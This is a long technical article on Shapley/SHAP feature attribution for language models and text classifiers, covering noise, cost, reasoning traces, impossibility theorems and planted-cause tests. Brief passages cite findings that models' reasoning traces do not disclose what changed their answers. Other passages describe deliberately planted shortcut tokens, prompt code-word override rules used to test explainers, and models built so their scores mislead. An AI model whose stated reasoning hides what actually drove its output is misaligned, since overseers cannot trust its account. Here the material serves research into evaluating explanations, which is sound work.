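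The paper reports that using ten random orders instead of 100 reduces the time on T5-XXL from about two hours to five minutes. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so this makes it about three times as large. That may be acceptable for finding the main passage but not for ranking words with similar scores.

TextGenSHAP also used its scores to reorder retrieved passages. On one set of questions, this raised a summary measure of how well the system found relevant passages from 84.2 to 88.5, so the scores evidently contain useful information. But reordering by the model's attention weights, which are a by-product of an ordinary run, reached 88.4, so this use alone wouldn't justify the extra computation that Shapley values require.

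### When the same prompt gives different answers

TextGenSHAP avoided randomness by always choosing the most likely token. Chatbots usually don't do this, and Naudot and colleagues studied how the resulting randomness affects Shapley values. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini prompts that listed four to ten symptoms and asked which disease the patient most likely had, treating each symptom as a feature. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to a low 0.2. The value of each coalition of symptoms was the similarity between the embeddings of the model's answer to that coalition and its answer to the full list.

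The rule that scores add up to the total depends on cancellation. With two symptoms, fever and rash, the Shapley values are

φ(fever) = ½ × [ v(fever) − v(∅) ] + ½ × [ v(both) − v(rash) ]

φ(rash) = ½ × [ v(rash) − v(∅) ] + ½ × [ v(both) − v(fever) ]

When we add the two lines, v(fever) and v(rash) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave v(both) − v(∅). But if the software runs the model again each time it needs v(fever), it may get two different values, which don't cancel.

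Suppose v(∅) is 0.2 and v(rash) is 0.5. v(both) is 1 because the full answer is identical to itself. The prompt with fever alone gives an answer whose similarity is 0.8 on one run and 0.6 on another. The scores should add up to v(both) − v(∅), which is 0.8.

| Value used for fever alone | Score of fever | Score of rash | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for the first score, 0.6 for the second | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
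| 0.8 for both | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 for both | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

In the last two rows, the software queries the model once per coalition and caches the answer. Naudot and colleagues prove that caching restores the sum rule, since each coalition then has a single fixed value. Caching also saves runs, but they warn that it can make the model look less random than it is. A dashboard based on either row would show numbers that add up exactly, but the user wouldn't know that another run of the same prompt could have widened the gap between fever and rash from 0.10 to 0.30.

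Caching the model's answers doesn't guarantee a score of zero for an irrelevant symptom. The null-player rule applies only if the recorded values are exactly the same with and without the symptom. Even if the model ignores "itching" completely, the prompts with and without it are separate coalitions, each with its own random answer. The two answers will often differ slightly, giving itching a small score due only to noise.

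Asking the model several times per coalition and averaging the results reduces this noise. Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging doesn't restore the sum rule if the software draws new answers each time it needs a value. Storing the average solves this problem, because each coalition then has one fixed value again. Software that also stored how much the answers varied could display that variation next to each score. The drawback is that five answers per coalition take five times as many runs.

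Exact scores are expensive even with one answer each, so Naudot and colleagues also tested a sliding window. The software takes a few neighbouring features, keeps everything outside the window in the prompt, and computes Shapley values within the window. It then moves the window along by one feature and averages each feature's scores over all the windows that contained it. A window of one feature is leave-one-out, and a window that covers the whole prompt gives the full Shapley value. For ten symptoms, the methods need roughly these numbers of model runs:

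| Method | Runs for ten symptoms | Do the scores always add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value with fresh answers | 10,240 | No |
| Shapley value with cached answers | 1,024 | Yes |
| Sliding window of three | Up to 64 | No |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No |

A window can make the scores depend on the order of the list. Suppose either fever or chills is enough for a diagnosis, and the prompt lists fever, chills, cough and rash. The Shapley values are 1/2 for fever and 1/2 for chills. With a window of two, fever still gets 1/2 but chills gets only 1/4, because chills also appears in a second window where fever is always present. If the prompt lists fever first and chills last, no window contains both, and both score zero. Naudot and colleagues use a different four-feature example to prove that windows break the sum and symmetry rules. The scores they print for it don't follow from their algorithm,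 which gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2. The algorithm's scores also break both rules, because they add up to 3.25 instead of 2, and two interchangeable features get 1 and 3/4.

In the experiment, the cached scores stayed closest to the fresh-answer Shapley values as the number of symptoms varied. Leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and a window of three fell in between. Naudot and colleagues conclude that a smaller window doesn't make the scores proportionally worse, so the saving can be worthwhile. But the Shapley values they compared against were also random, and they tested only one model on short lists. A window would work much less well on a document whose related facts are pages apart.

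*TokenSHAP* (2024) estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt from a random sample of coalitions. Critics argue that its sampling is unstable and that the paper doesn't analyse whether the estimates still satisfy the Shapley rules. The scores can vary because the software picks different coalitions and because the model gives different answers. Caching reduces only the second kind of variation, and only partly. The paper claims that TokenSHAP is more consistent and faithful than existing methods and agrees more closely with human judgment. Agreement with human judgment is evidence of plausibility, and a method can be more consistent than others without being consistent enough to rank words.

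### Scoring sources without running the model again

A search engine that pays publishers for their contribution to an answer needs one score per source, and hundreds of runs would take too long. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) avoids rerunning the search model by using a second model to split the finished answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. For each point, a coalition of sources gets the highest score among its members, and the coalition's value is the average of these scores.

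This value function makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. Suppose three sources support a point with strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The first two both provide support up to 0.6, so they share that part equally and get 0.3 each. Only the first provides the remaining 0.3, so the scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9. The software repeats this for every key point and averages the results.

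On questions that require combining facts from two documents, MaxShapley identified the sources that people had marked as relevant about as well as KernelSHAP did, using about a fifteenth as many tokens. Each question had only six candidate sources, so the exact Shapley calculation needed 64 coalitions of sources. MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as that exact calculation.

Patel and colleagues also found a weakness in the usual alternative, in which a model writes a new answer for each coalition and a judge model grades it. Their judge gave average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that people would consider equivalent. A value function based on such grades can credit a source that changed only the answer's wording, even at temperature zero.

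MaxShapley's scores measure whether a source supports the answer, not whether the model used it. A source that states a fact gets credit even if the model had already learned that fact in training. The scores may be a reasonable basis for paying publishers, but they can't explain why the model gave its answer. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to TokenSHAP, has a similar limit. It scores context tokens by how much each one helps a nearest-neighbour search predict a chosen word of the answer. The calculation is exact for the search, but the search is only a stand-in for how the model itself chooses the word.

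### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before their answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) divides a run of such a model into the input context, the trace and the final answer. An explainer that removes part of the context must either keep the original trace or have the model write a new one, and the two choices can give opposite results.

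Suppose a prompt says that a train leaves at 14:10 and takes 50 minutes. The model writes "14:10 plus 50 minutes is 15:00" in its reasoning trace and then answers "15:00". If the software deletes the departure time from the prompt but keeps the trace, "15:00" remains almost certain, so the departure time scores close to zero. If the model has to reason again without the departure time, it can't work out the answer, and the score is large. The first score measures only the departure time's direct effect on the answer, while the second also includes its effect through the reasoning, which is usually what a user wants to know.

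*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes how, in models that read both images and text, existing methods give the reasoning tokens strong scores for the final answer but give weak scores to the parts of the image that the reasoning came from. It proposes a method that adds up the effects along all paths through the reasoning trace.

Scoring the trace can be just as uninformative. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found that, for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the last line of a trace alone kept most of the trace's contribution to short-answer accuracy. A heat map of the trace might therefore highlight the line that states the conclusion, which tells the user almost nothing about how the model reached it. The paper also found that correct evidence improved accuracy more when the model wrote its trace from that evidence than when the evidence was present only when it answered.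 An explainer that keeps the old trace would miss this benefit.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score every step of a trace instead of only the answer. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence or step at a time and measures how the log-probability of each later step changes. It then fits a linear model to the changes. A prompt of five sentences and an output of 40 steps need only 45 altered texts. The result is a table of the effect of each sentence or step on every later step. In the train example, the table could link the departure time to the calculation and the calculation to the answer, even though the departure time has almost no direct effect on the answer.

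In removal tests on school mathematics problems, AttriCoT outperformed an earlier sentence-masking method by up to 15–30%, depending on the model. Like other leave-one-out methods, it handles duplicates poorly, which matters because reasoning models often repeat themselves. Wei and colleagues also tested a version that removes pairs of steps, which could reveal some of these repetitions but takes twice the computation.

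*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the altered runs by using the model's internal calculations. It masks the context, measures the change in the log-probability of a fixed response, and traces that change back through the network to individual tokens. In tests that hide a relevant passage in a long text, it found between 5.7 and 24.3 percentage points more of the relevant material than FlashTrace, an earlier method. DeltaTrace requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely give.

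AttriCoT and DeltaTrace both explain one fixed piece of writing, and neither shows how the model would have reasoned if the prompt had been different. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant text to mathematics problems significantly changed the length of models' reasoning traces. In the traces the researchers inspected, the model only briefly noted the extra text and dismissed it. A reader of such a trace or its heat-map would have little reason to suspect that the extra text had changed how long the model reasoned.

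Measuring effects of this kind requires many new traces because traces vary from run to run. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether a hint inserted into the trace changes the answer, using 100 generations per question for each condition and model. Even a modest explanation uses many tokens. If a prompt has ten sentences and each trace takes 2,000 tokens, leave-one-out uses 110,000 tokens to generate five traces each for the original prompt and its ten altered versions. Exact Shapley values would use more than ten million.

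## A theorem on what SHAP scores allow a user to infer

Dashboard users often want to know how changing the text would affect the prediction, for example whether a review would lose its positive label without a certain word. Suppose the outputs of two classifiers depend only on whether a review contains the words "gripping" and "witty". The first outputs 1 (positive) only if both words appear, and the second outputs 1 if either appears.

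| | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Output with "gripping" only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with "witty" only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each word | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Drop in output after deleting one word | 1 | 0 |

With the first classifier, all the credit goes to whichever word is added later, and with the second, to whichever is added earlier. Each word is added before the other in half the orders, so both words score 1/2 with either classifier. The two dashboards would be identical, with the same baseline, output and colours. But if "witty" is deleted, the review loses its label with the first classifier and keeps it with the second.

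These are exact Shapley values, so a larger sample wouldn't help. Intermediate cases give the same scores. If either word alone gives an output of t, each word's score is ½t + ½(1 − t) = ½ for any t, while deleting one word lowers the output by 1 − t. The same two scores are therefore compatible with any drop between 0 and 1. For two words, a dashboard shows three numbers (a baseline and two scores), while the model has four coalition outputs. For 20 words, it shows 21 numbers, while the model has 1,048,576 coalition outputs.

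Leave-one-out can also miss words that matter. Under the "either" rule, it gives both warning signs in the medical note a score of zero. For two words, the SHAP scores omit the interaction, which is +1 under the first rule and −1 under the "either" rule. A word's effect in the full text equals its Shapley value plus half the interaction, which gives 1 and 0 here. (For "not" in "not good", the sum is −3 − 2 = −5.) If a dashboard displayed the interaction beside the scores, a user could calculate the effect of deleting a word, at least for two words.

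### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for features that vary continuously, such as a person's income. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linearity is closely related to additivity. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along the path from the baseline to the input.

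The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as all functions built from enough straight-line pieces. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

The user tries to infer from the scores how the model behaves near the input. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. A developer may want to know whether the output depends at all on a feature the model should ignore. The user can apply any rule to the scores to reach an answer, including one that is partly random.

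For the loan question, let sensitivity be the lowest probability that the rule answers "raises" across all models for which that is true. Let specificity be the lowest probability that it answers "lowers" across all models for which that is true. The theorem says that, for every rule,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Guessing achieves the same, because someone who ignores the scores and answers "raises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p.

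A model with one feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose the feature is a number from 0 to 10 and its current value is 5. The baseline is the model's average output over the whole range, so the score is the output at 5 minus that average. Between 4 and 6, the output is a straight line that either rises or falls and equals 0.5 at 5. The output is constant everywhere else.

| Output between 4 and 6 | Output elsewhere | Average output | Score |
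|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.26 | +0.24 |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.26 | +0.24 |
| Rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.74 | −0.24 |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.74 | −0.24 |

The first two models behave in opposite ways near 5 but have the same score, so a rule based on the score must treat them alike. If the rule outputs "raises" with probability p, it is right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. Its worst-case probabilities of being right about each kind of model therefore add up to at most 1. The third model behaves exactly like the first near 5 but has the opposite score, because the score also depends on outputs far from the input.

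The argument extends to many features by linearity. In a model that adds up one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function, so the far-off outputs can be adjusted one feature at a time. The result also implies that someone could deliberately build a model whose scores mislead users.

The theorem's comparison with guessing concerns the worst case in a large class of models. A trained model may be far from that case, so scores could still be informative about most models that people use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested attribution methods on five tabular and three image datasets, where SHAP often did little better than guessing. These results suggest that the problem also arises in practice, but none of the datasets contained text.

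The theorem doesn't directly cover a text dashboard either. A word is either present or absent, with no values in between. Also, the theorem's version of SHAP averages over many replacement values, whereas SHAP's text masker inserts a fixed token. But the last step of the proof needs only two models with equal scores and different behaviour, such as the classifiers for "gripping" and "witty". As long as both classifiers are possible, no rule that uses only the baseline, the output and the scores can beat guessing, in the worst case, at telling whether a deletion would change the label.

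*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also has a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features. The two-word example is consistent with that result, since one extra number for the pair is enough to tell the rules apart.

### Irrelevant features with large scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a separate criticism, based on logic, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if dropping any feature would remove the guarantee.

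A word is relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, even if deleting it alone wouldn't change the prediction. Suppose a review contains "gripping" and "witty". If the model needs both words for its prediction, the only minimal sufficient set contains both. If either word is enough, each forms a minimal sufficient set by itself. Both words are relevant in either case, but deleting one changes the prediction only in the first.

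*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a very small counterexample. With words as the features, it could involve a model that assigns priority scores to help desk messages and a message to explain that contains both "urgent" and "invoice".

| Words in the message | Priority |
|---|---|
| "urgent" and "invoice" | 1 |
| "urgent" only | 1 |
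| "invoice" only | 1.5 |
| Neither | −0.5 |

"Urgent" guarantees a priority of 1 with or without "invoice", so "invoice" is irrelevant. Deleting "urgent" raises the priority to 1.5. The value function here averages over all versions of the message that agree with the coalition, treating them as equally likely, which gives a baseline of 0.75. "Urgent" adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, so it scores 0. "Invoice" adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it scores 0.25.

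A dashboard would leave "urgent" uncoloured and highlight "invoice". The ranking doesn't depend much on the averaging. If the explainer masks missing words instead and the masks act like absent words, the baseline is −0.5. "Urgent" then scores 0.5 and "invoice" scores 1, so the irrelevant word still ranks first.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) measures how common such cases are by examining every rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. That leaves 65,534 rules with 16 inputs each. The last column below divides the paper's counts by the total of 1,048,544 inputs.

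| Problem | Rules with at least one such input | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The paper emphasises the percentages for rules, which look worse because each rule has 16 chances to fail. The last column is more useful to someone reading a single explanation. However, most of the rules it covers are arbitrary tables of answers, unlike anything a developer would train a classifier to do. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones with any number of features, but it does not show how often this happens in a language model.

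One defence of SHAP is that "irrelevant" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A rule from Huang and Marques-Silva's first paper can be restated as a loan decision. If the applicant has a job, the bank looks only at salary, and otherwise only at savings. An applicant with a job, a low salary and large savings is refused. The savings are irrelevant in this narrower sense because the job and the low salary guarantee the refusal, but SHAP gives them a score of +1/8 towards approval.

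The applicant might well agree with the SHAP score. Without the job, those savings would have secured the loan, so in that sense they count in the applicant's favour. The score averages over such hypothetical cases, whereas the logical definition depends only on what guarantees the actual decision. This defence of SHAP is weaker for the help-desk message, where "urgent" scores zero although it is the only word whose deletion would change the priority.

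Another reply is that the value function is at fault. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that other definitions of Shapley values for explanations exist, and Létoffé and colleagues now make the reply explicitly. They propose a value function that gives a coalition 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the help-desk example, "urgent" scores 1 and "invoice" scores 0.

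These corrected scores respect relevance, but a user still can't infer from them what an edit would do. If a review needs both "gripping" and "witty" to get the label, only the pair guarantees it, and each word gets 1/2. If either word suffices, each alone guarantees the label, and each again gets 1/2. Deleting one of the two words would change the label only in the first case.

Critics can also object that the counterexamples are toy models. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* responds that nobody can compute exact Shapley values for the complex classifiers in practical use, so a comparison on those models is unrealistic. That is fair, but how often the problem occurs in large models is still unknown. A related objection is that models with a few discrete outputs are unrepresentative. Létoffé and colleagues answered it by constructing a continuous model with the same fault, in which a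 small change in the input can't cause an abrupt jump in the output.

Létoffé and colleagues also compared the rankings from corrected scores with those from the SHAP library on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 when the top features match. The average overlap ranged from 0.00 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris dataset. The two methods use different value functions, so a low overlap can't show which ranking is more useful.

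### Good properties and correct answers

The usual argument for Shapley values relies on Shapley's uniqueness proof, which shows that, for a given value function, any other method violates at least one of the four properties.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, extend this case to financial text. They replace missing words with a neutral baseline text and prove that the resulting Shapley values have several further properties. Three of them are:

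- If a word never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the text, its score is not negative.
- If changing a word to a stronger one never lowers the output, the stronger word's score is at least as high.
- If using one word in place of its baseline always gives at least as high an output as doing so with another word instead, the first word's score is at least as high.

They illustrate the second property with FinBERT, a classifier for the tone of financial news. In a sentence about a company's quarterly earnings, "strong" scores 0.95, and "stable" in the same position scores 0.57. Users would not trust a method that scored "stable" higher if the model consistently treated "strong" as more positive.

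But all three properties let us infer something about the scores from the model's behaviour, while a user has to infer the behaviour from the scores. By the first property, a word that never hurts gets a non-negative score. A word with a positive score can still hurt, though, as "good" does in "not good".

Chen and Guo's own sector classification example provides a direct test. A model assigns a short company description to an industry, and they publish its output for all four combinations of the words "AI" and "lending".

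| Words in the description | Probability of "finance" | Probability of "technology" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| "AI" only | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| "lending" only | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.56 |

For the finance label, "lending" scores +0.48 and "AI" scores −0.31. Deleting "lending" lowers the finance probability by 0.30, while deleting "AI" raises it by 0.49 and moves the company from technology to finance. A user who relied on the scores to judge which deletion changes the probability more would naturally pick "lending", which is the wrong answer, even though the scores have every property that Chen and Guo prove.

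Chen and Guo make this kind of inference. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" scores 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04. They cite the third property to conclude that gross margin matters more for Tesla, then give sensible business reasons why it should. But to use the property, they would first have to show that "gross margin" has the larger effect whatever the rest of the sentence is, and the higher score can't establish that. Their plausible explanation about car manufacturing makes this missing step easy to overlook.

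Some inferences from scores are valid. If an exact score is negative, the first property implies that the word lowers the output in at least one context. More generally, a Shapley value is a weighted average of a word's effects across coalitions, so the effect is at least as large as the score in at least one coalition and no larger than the score in at least one. For "lending", these effects are 0.66 and 0.30. But with a longer text, the user doesn't know which coalition has the large effect, and it may be one where all but two words are masked.

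The scores are most useful when the question is how to divide a total. Chen and Guo asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risks that Silicon Valley Bank disclosed in its annual report for 2022, the year before it collapsed. The model rated them 10 out of 10. Shapley values divided this rating among the report's six headings, with 4.04 for credit risks, 2.75 for market and liquidity risks and smaller amounts for the rest. This is a reasonable way to divide the rating, but it doesn't mean that the bank would have scored 7.25 if it had omitted the section on market and liquidity risks.

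*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already argued that the game-theoretic properties may not match what people expect from an explanation. It advises against using such scores except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Dividing a risk rating is arguably such a setting, but predicting the effect of an edit generally isn't.

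### What else a user needs to know

The main reply to the theorem is that users don't have to rely on scores alone. They may know something about the model that rules out the troublesome cases. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for example. If a model multiplies each feature xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds the results, the SHAP score is

φᵢ = wᵢ × ( xᵢ − average of xᵢ )

If the feature's value differs from its average, anyone who knows both can recover the weight and predict the effect of any change.

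A simple text classifier that adds a fixed weight to the log-odds for each word it finds has the same advantage. If the baseline is a text without those words, each word's score in log-odds is exactly how much the log-odds would drop if the word were deleted. The user has to know from how the developer built the classifier that it contains no interactions between words, because the scores would look the same if it did. This assumption is clearly false for a language model, in which "not" changes the effect of "good".

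Alternatively, users can test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first state exactly what they want to find out, then run the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. They show that this simple approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. To find out whether a review would keep its label without "witty", a user can delete the word and rerun the classifier. For two words, four runs cover every combination of keeping or deleting each one, which provides all the information about them that any SHAP score could summarise.

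Direct evaluation takes more work for continuous features, because even a narrow range contains infinitely many values. The guarantee that Bilodeau and colleagues prove for this method can require about 20,000 model runs. That would take just under six minutes at the speed of the BERT classifier in the 2023 study of random seeds, about 0.017 seconds per run, and five and a half hours at one second per run. But KernelSHAP needed 8,000 samples to give fairly stable rankings in the same study, so computing SHAP scores isn't necessarily quick either.

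A direct test shows only the effect of the edit the user tries. Deleting "witty" doesn't show what would happen if the reviewer had written "dull" instead, and a deletion can leave unnatural text, which is also a problem for SHAP. Testing combinations of edits also quickly increases the number of runs. The science-fiction review has about 130 tokens, so deleting each token on its own takes about 130 runs beyond the original, and deleting every pair takes another 8,385.

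SHAP can help a user choose which of these edits to try. Under the "either" rule, deleting "gripping" or "witty" alone has no effect, so a user who tested only single deletions would conclude that neither word mattered. Scores of 1/2 for both words are a good reason to try deleting them together, which removes the positive label. But a shortlist based on scores can miss a word that matters. In the help-desk message, "urgent" scored zero even though removing that word alone would have changed the priority.

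## Tests in which the cause of the prediction is known

Researchers can test an explanation by making a model respond to words they choose, putting those words in a text and checking whether the explanation ranks them at the top. They can't check a heat-map this way for an ordinary film review, because nobody knows exactly which words the classifier relied on.

### Shortcuts planted in training data

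According to research cited in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. To test whether explanations can expose such shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts and set the labels by a rule. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In harder versions, a token counted only if a second token was also present, or the order of two tokens determined the label.

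Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixture of original and altered texts, then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule linking the shortcut to the label. These classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on texts containing the shortcut. Classifiers trained only on original texts were 50% accurate on the texts containing the shortcut, the same as guessing, so the other words in those texts didn't help predict the label.

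One of the methods they tested was LIME, which dates from 2016. Like KernelSHAP, LIME removes random sets of words, runs the model on each altered text and fits a linear regression whose coefficients become the scores. But LIME weights the altered texts differently. The weight of a coalition S in a text of n words is

π(S) = exp( −d² / σ² ), where d = 1 − √( |S| / n )

and σ controls how fast the weight falls as the text loses words. A text with one word missing therefore weighs more than a text with one word left, whereas KernelSHAP gives those two the same weight. LIME's scores also don't have to add up to the difference between the baseline and the output.

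The table shows what share of the top-ranked tokens in short film reviews were planted. The "gradient size" method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers representing each token. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

| Classifier and method | One token | Token with companion | Two tokens in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
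| BERT, gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LSTM, gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Gradient size was nearly perfect for BERT but missed half of the paired tokens for the LSTM, although it had found almost all the single tokens. A test with only single words would not have revealed this weakness, and an earlier planted-data study by Sippy and colleagues (2020) used only single words. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP.

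### Code words in a medical note

Delaunay did test KernelSHAP, on the fast decision models discussed earlier. TypeSafe AI launched the first of these, Jev, in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), explains that the developer defines the possible answers in advance and the model returns a probability for each. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, a company's software sends the model a customer's latest message and account details, along with the question of whether the customer is requesting a refund.

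Models that give the probability of a declared answer are easier to explain than chatbots, because that probability is already a number and nobody has to choose a way of scoring text. The open-weight models that Delaunay tested also gave identical outputs for identical requests, which removes one source of random variation.

SHAP scores can still explain the wrong output. Delaunay found that the "confidence" value given with each answer only measures how concentrated the probabilities are. One model gave its top answer a probability of 0.896 and a confidence of 0.632, so SHAP scores for the confidence would explain a different quantity from the probability. Asking two questions in the same request can also change the answers. On the smallest model, this reversed 11.7% of yes-or-no answers, so Delaunay asked each question separately when computing explanations.

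For the planted test, Delaunay wrote 86 cases based on routine medical notes, which the models would normally give less than a 2% probability of needing immediate care. The question included an instruction to classify the note as immediate if it mentioned certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The explainers removed words only from the note, so the instruction stayed in every coalition.

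Three of the models followed the rule in 88% to 94% of evaluations, but the smallest followed it in only 34%. Delaunay scored the explanations only where the model had followed the rule, since the rule can't have caused an answer that didn't follow it. For a rule with k code words, the table gives the share of the k top-ranked words that were code words.

| Rule for "immediate" | Evaluations | KernelSHAP | LIME | Leave-one-out | Random ranking |
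|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| One code word, with a decoy in the note | 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Both of two code words | 26 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Either of two code words | 28 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Any of three code words | 28 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

When a single code word forced the label, deleting it lowered the probability of "immediate" from about 98% to below 1%. Every method found the code word, and leave-one-out did so with the fewest model runs. KernelSHAP did better when any one of several code words was enough to force the label. With two of them in the note, deleting one left the probability between 97% and 99.9%. If the models had followed the rule perfectly, leave-one-out would have given both code words a score of zero. But the probability fell slightly, which was often enough to rank a code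 word above the words around it.

LIME probably did so badly with three code words because of how it weights samples. A text that keeps a random 80% of its words loses all three only 0.8% of the time, or about four times in 512 samples. In nearly all the other samples, the output stays close to 1, so the regression has little variation to fit. Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP also gives a lot of weight to texts with almost no words left, where a single code word raises the output from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

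KernelSHAP's perfect scores come from few cases. The 28 evaluations with three code words used at most 12 different notes, because Delaunay ran the same notes through several models and asked two types of question about each. Even 28 independent successes would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 10%. The random ranking found no code words under the "either" rule but 41% of them under the "any of three" rule. Independent random rankings would rarely differ that much, so the evaluations probably weren't independent.

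Delaunay says that the results cover every evaluation in which one of these four models obeyed. Based on the obedience rates, there should be 529 such evaluations, but only 148 were scored, including 20 in which the code word was in capitals. Most of the eligible evaluations therefore seem to be missing, and their results could be better or worse than those reported.

The code words were also easy to find. "Velvet" stands out in a medical note, and the instruction was labelled a mandatory override. A single word could raise the probability from below 2% to about 98%, whereas the evidence in an ordinary review is usually spread over many words with small effects. A rule in a prompt is also not much like a fault that a model picks up in training, such as the imagined classifier's reliance on "Marlow", because the developer who writes the prompt already knows the rule.

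Other words can also receive credit even when the ranking is correct. KernelSHAP gave 12% of its positive credit to words other than the code words under the "either" rule, and 19% under the "any of three" rule. A dashboard that always highlights five words would therefore highlight some irrelevant ones, though more faintly if it shows the size of each score.

### Recovering the rule

Finding "velvet" and "cobalt" does not tell a user whether the model needs both words or just one, since their Shapley values are the same in either case. Delaunay therefore also computed interaction scores for pairs of words. For words i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the interaction is

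v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction index averages this over all such coalitions, weighting each by |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!, which serves the same purpose as the weight in the Shapley value. A positive index means the words have more effect together than separately, as under the "both" rule, and a negative index means they duplicate each other, as under the "either" rule.

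The usual obstacle to computing interactions is the number of coalitions. Delaunay avoided it by computing interactions only among the highest-ranked words, which took at most 64 model runs. This works if the first ranking is right, but a word that KernelSHAP wrongly ranks low, like "urgent" in the help-desk message, would be left out.

The next table shows how often the method found all the right pairs with the right sign.

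| Rule | Interactions in probability | Interactions in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 82% | 100% |
| Any of three | 57% | 89% |
| Both of two | 100% | 92% |

Log-odds helped when any one of several words was sufficient, which Delaunay attributes to the way probabilities bunch up near 1. Log-odds did slightly worse under the "both" rule, where a note with only one of the two code words has a probability close to 0 and log-odds magnify small changes. A user who doesn't know the rule can't know which scale will recover it, so it makes sense to compute both. This needs no extra model runs because both scales use the same outputs.

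A method that needs less computation deletes each word separately and then the pair, always starting from the complete note. It recovered the "any of three" rule in only one of 28 evaluations on either scale, because the interaction between two of the code words depends on whether the third is present. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when the third word is missing and 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 when it is present. Deleting pairs from the complete note measures only the second case, so the words seem not to interact. The Shapley interaction index averages the two cases, which gives −1/2.

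A user who tests the model by hand faces the same difficulty, because deleting one or two of the three code words does not change the prediction. KernelSHAP's ranking would give the user a reason to delete all three together.

### Clinical sentences and commands

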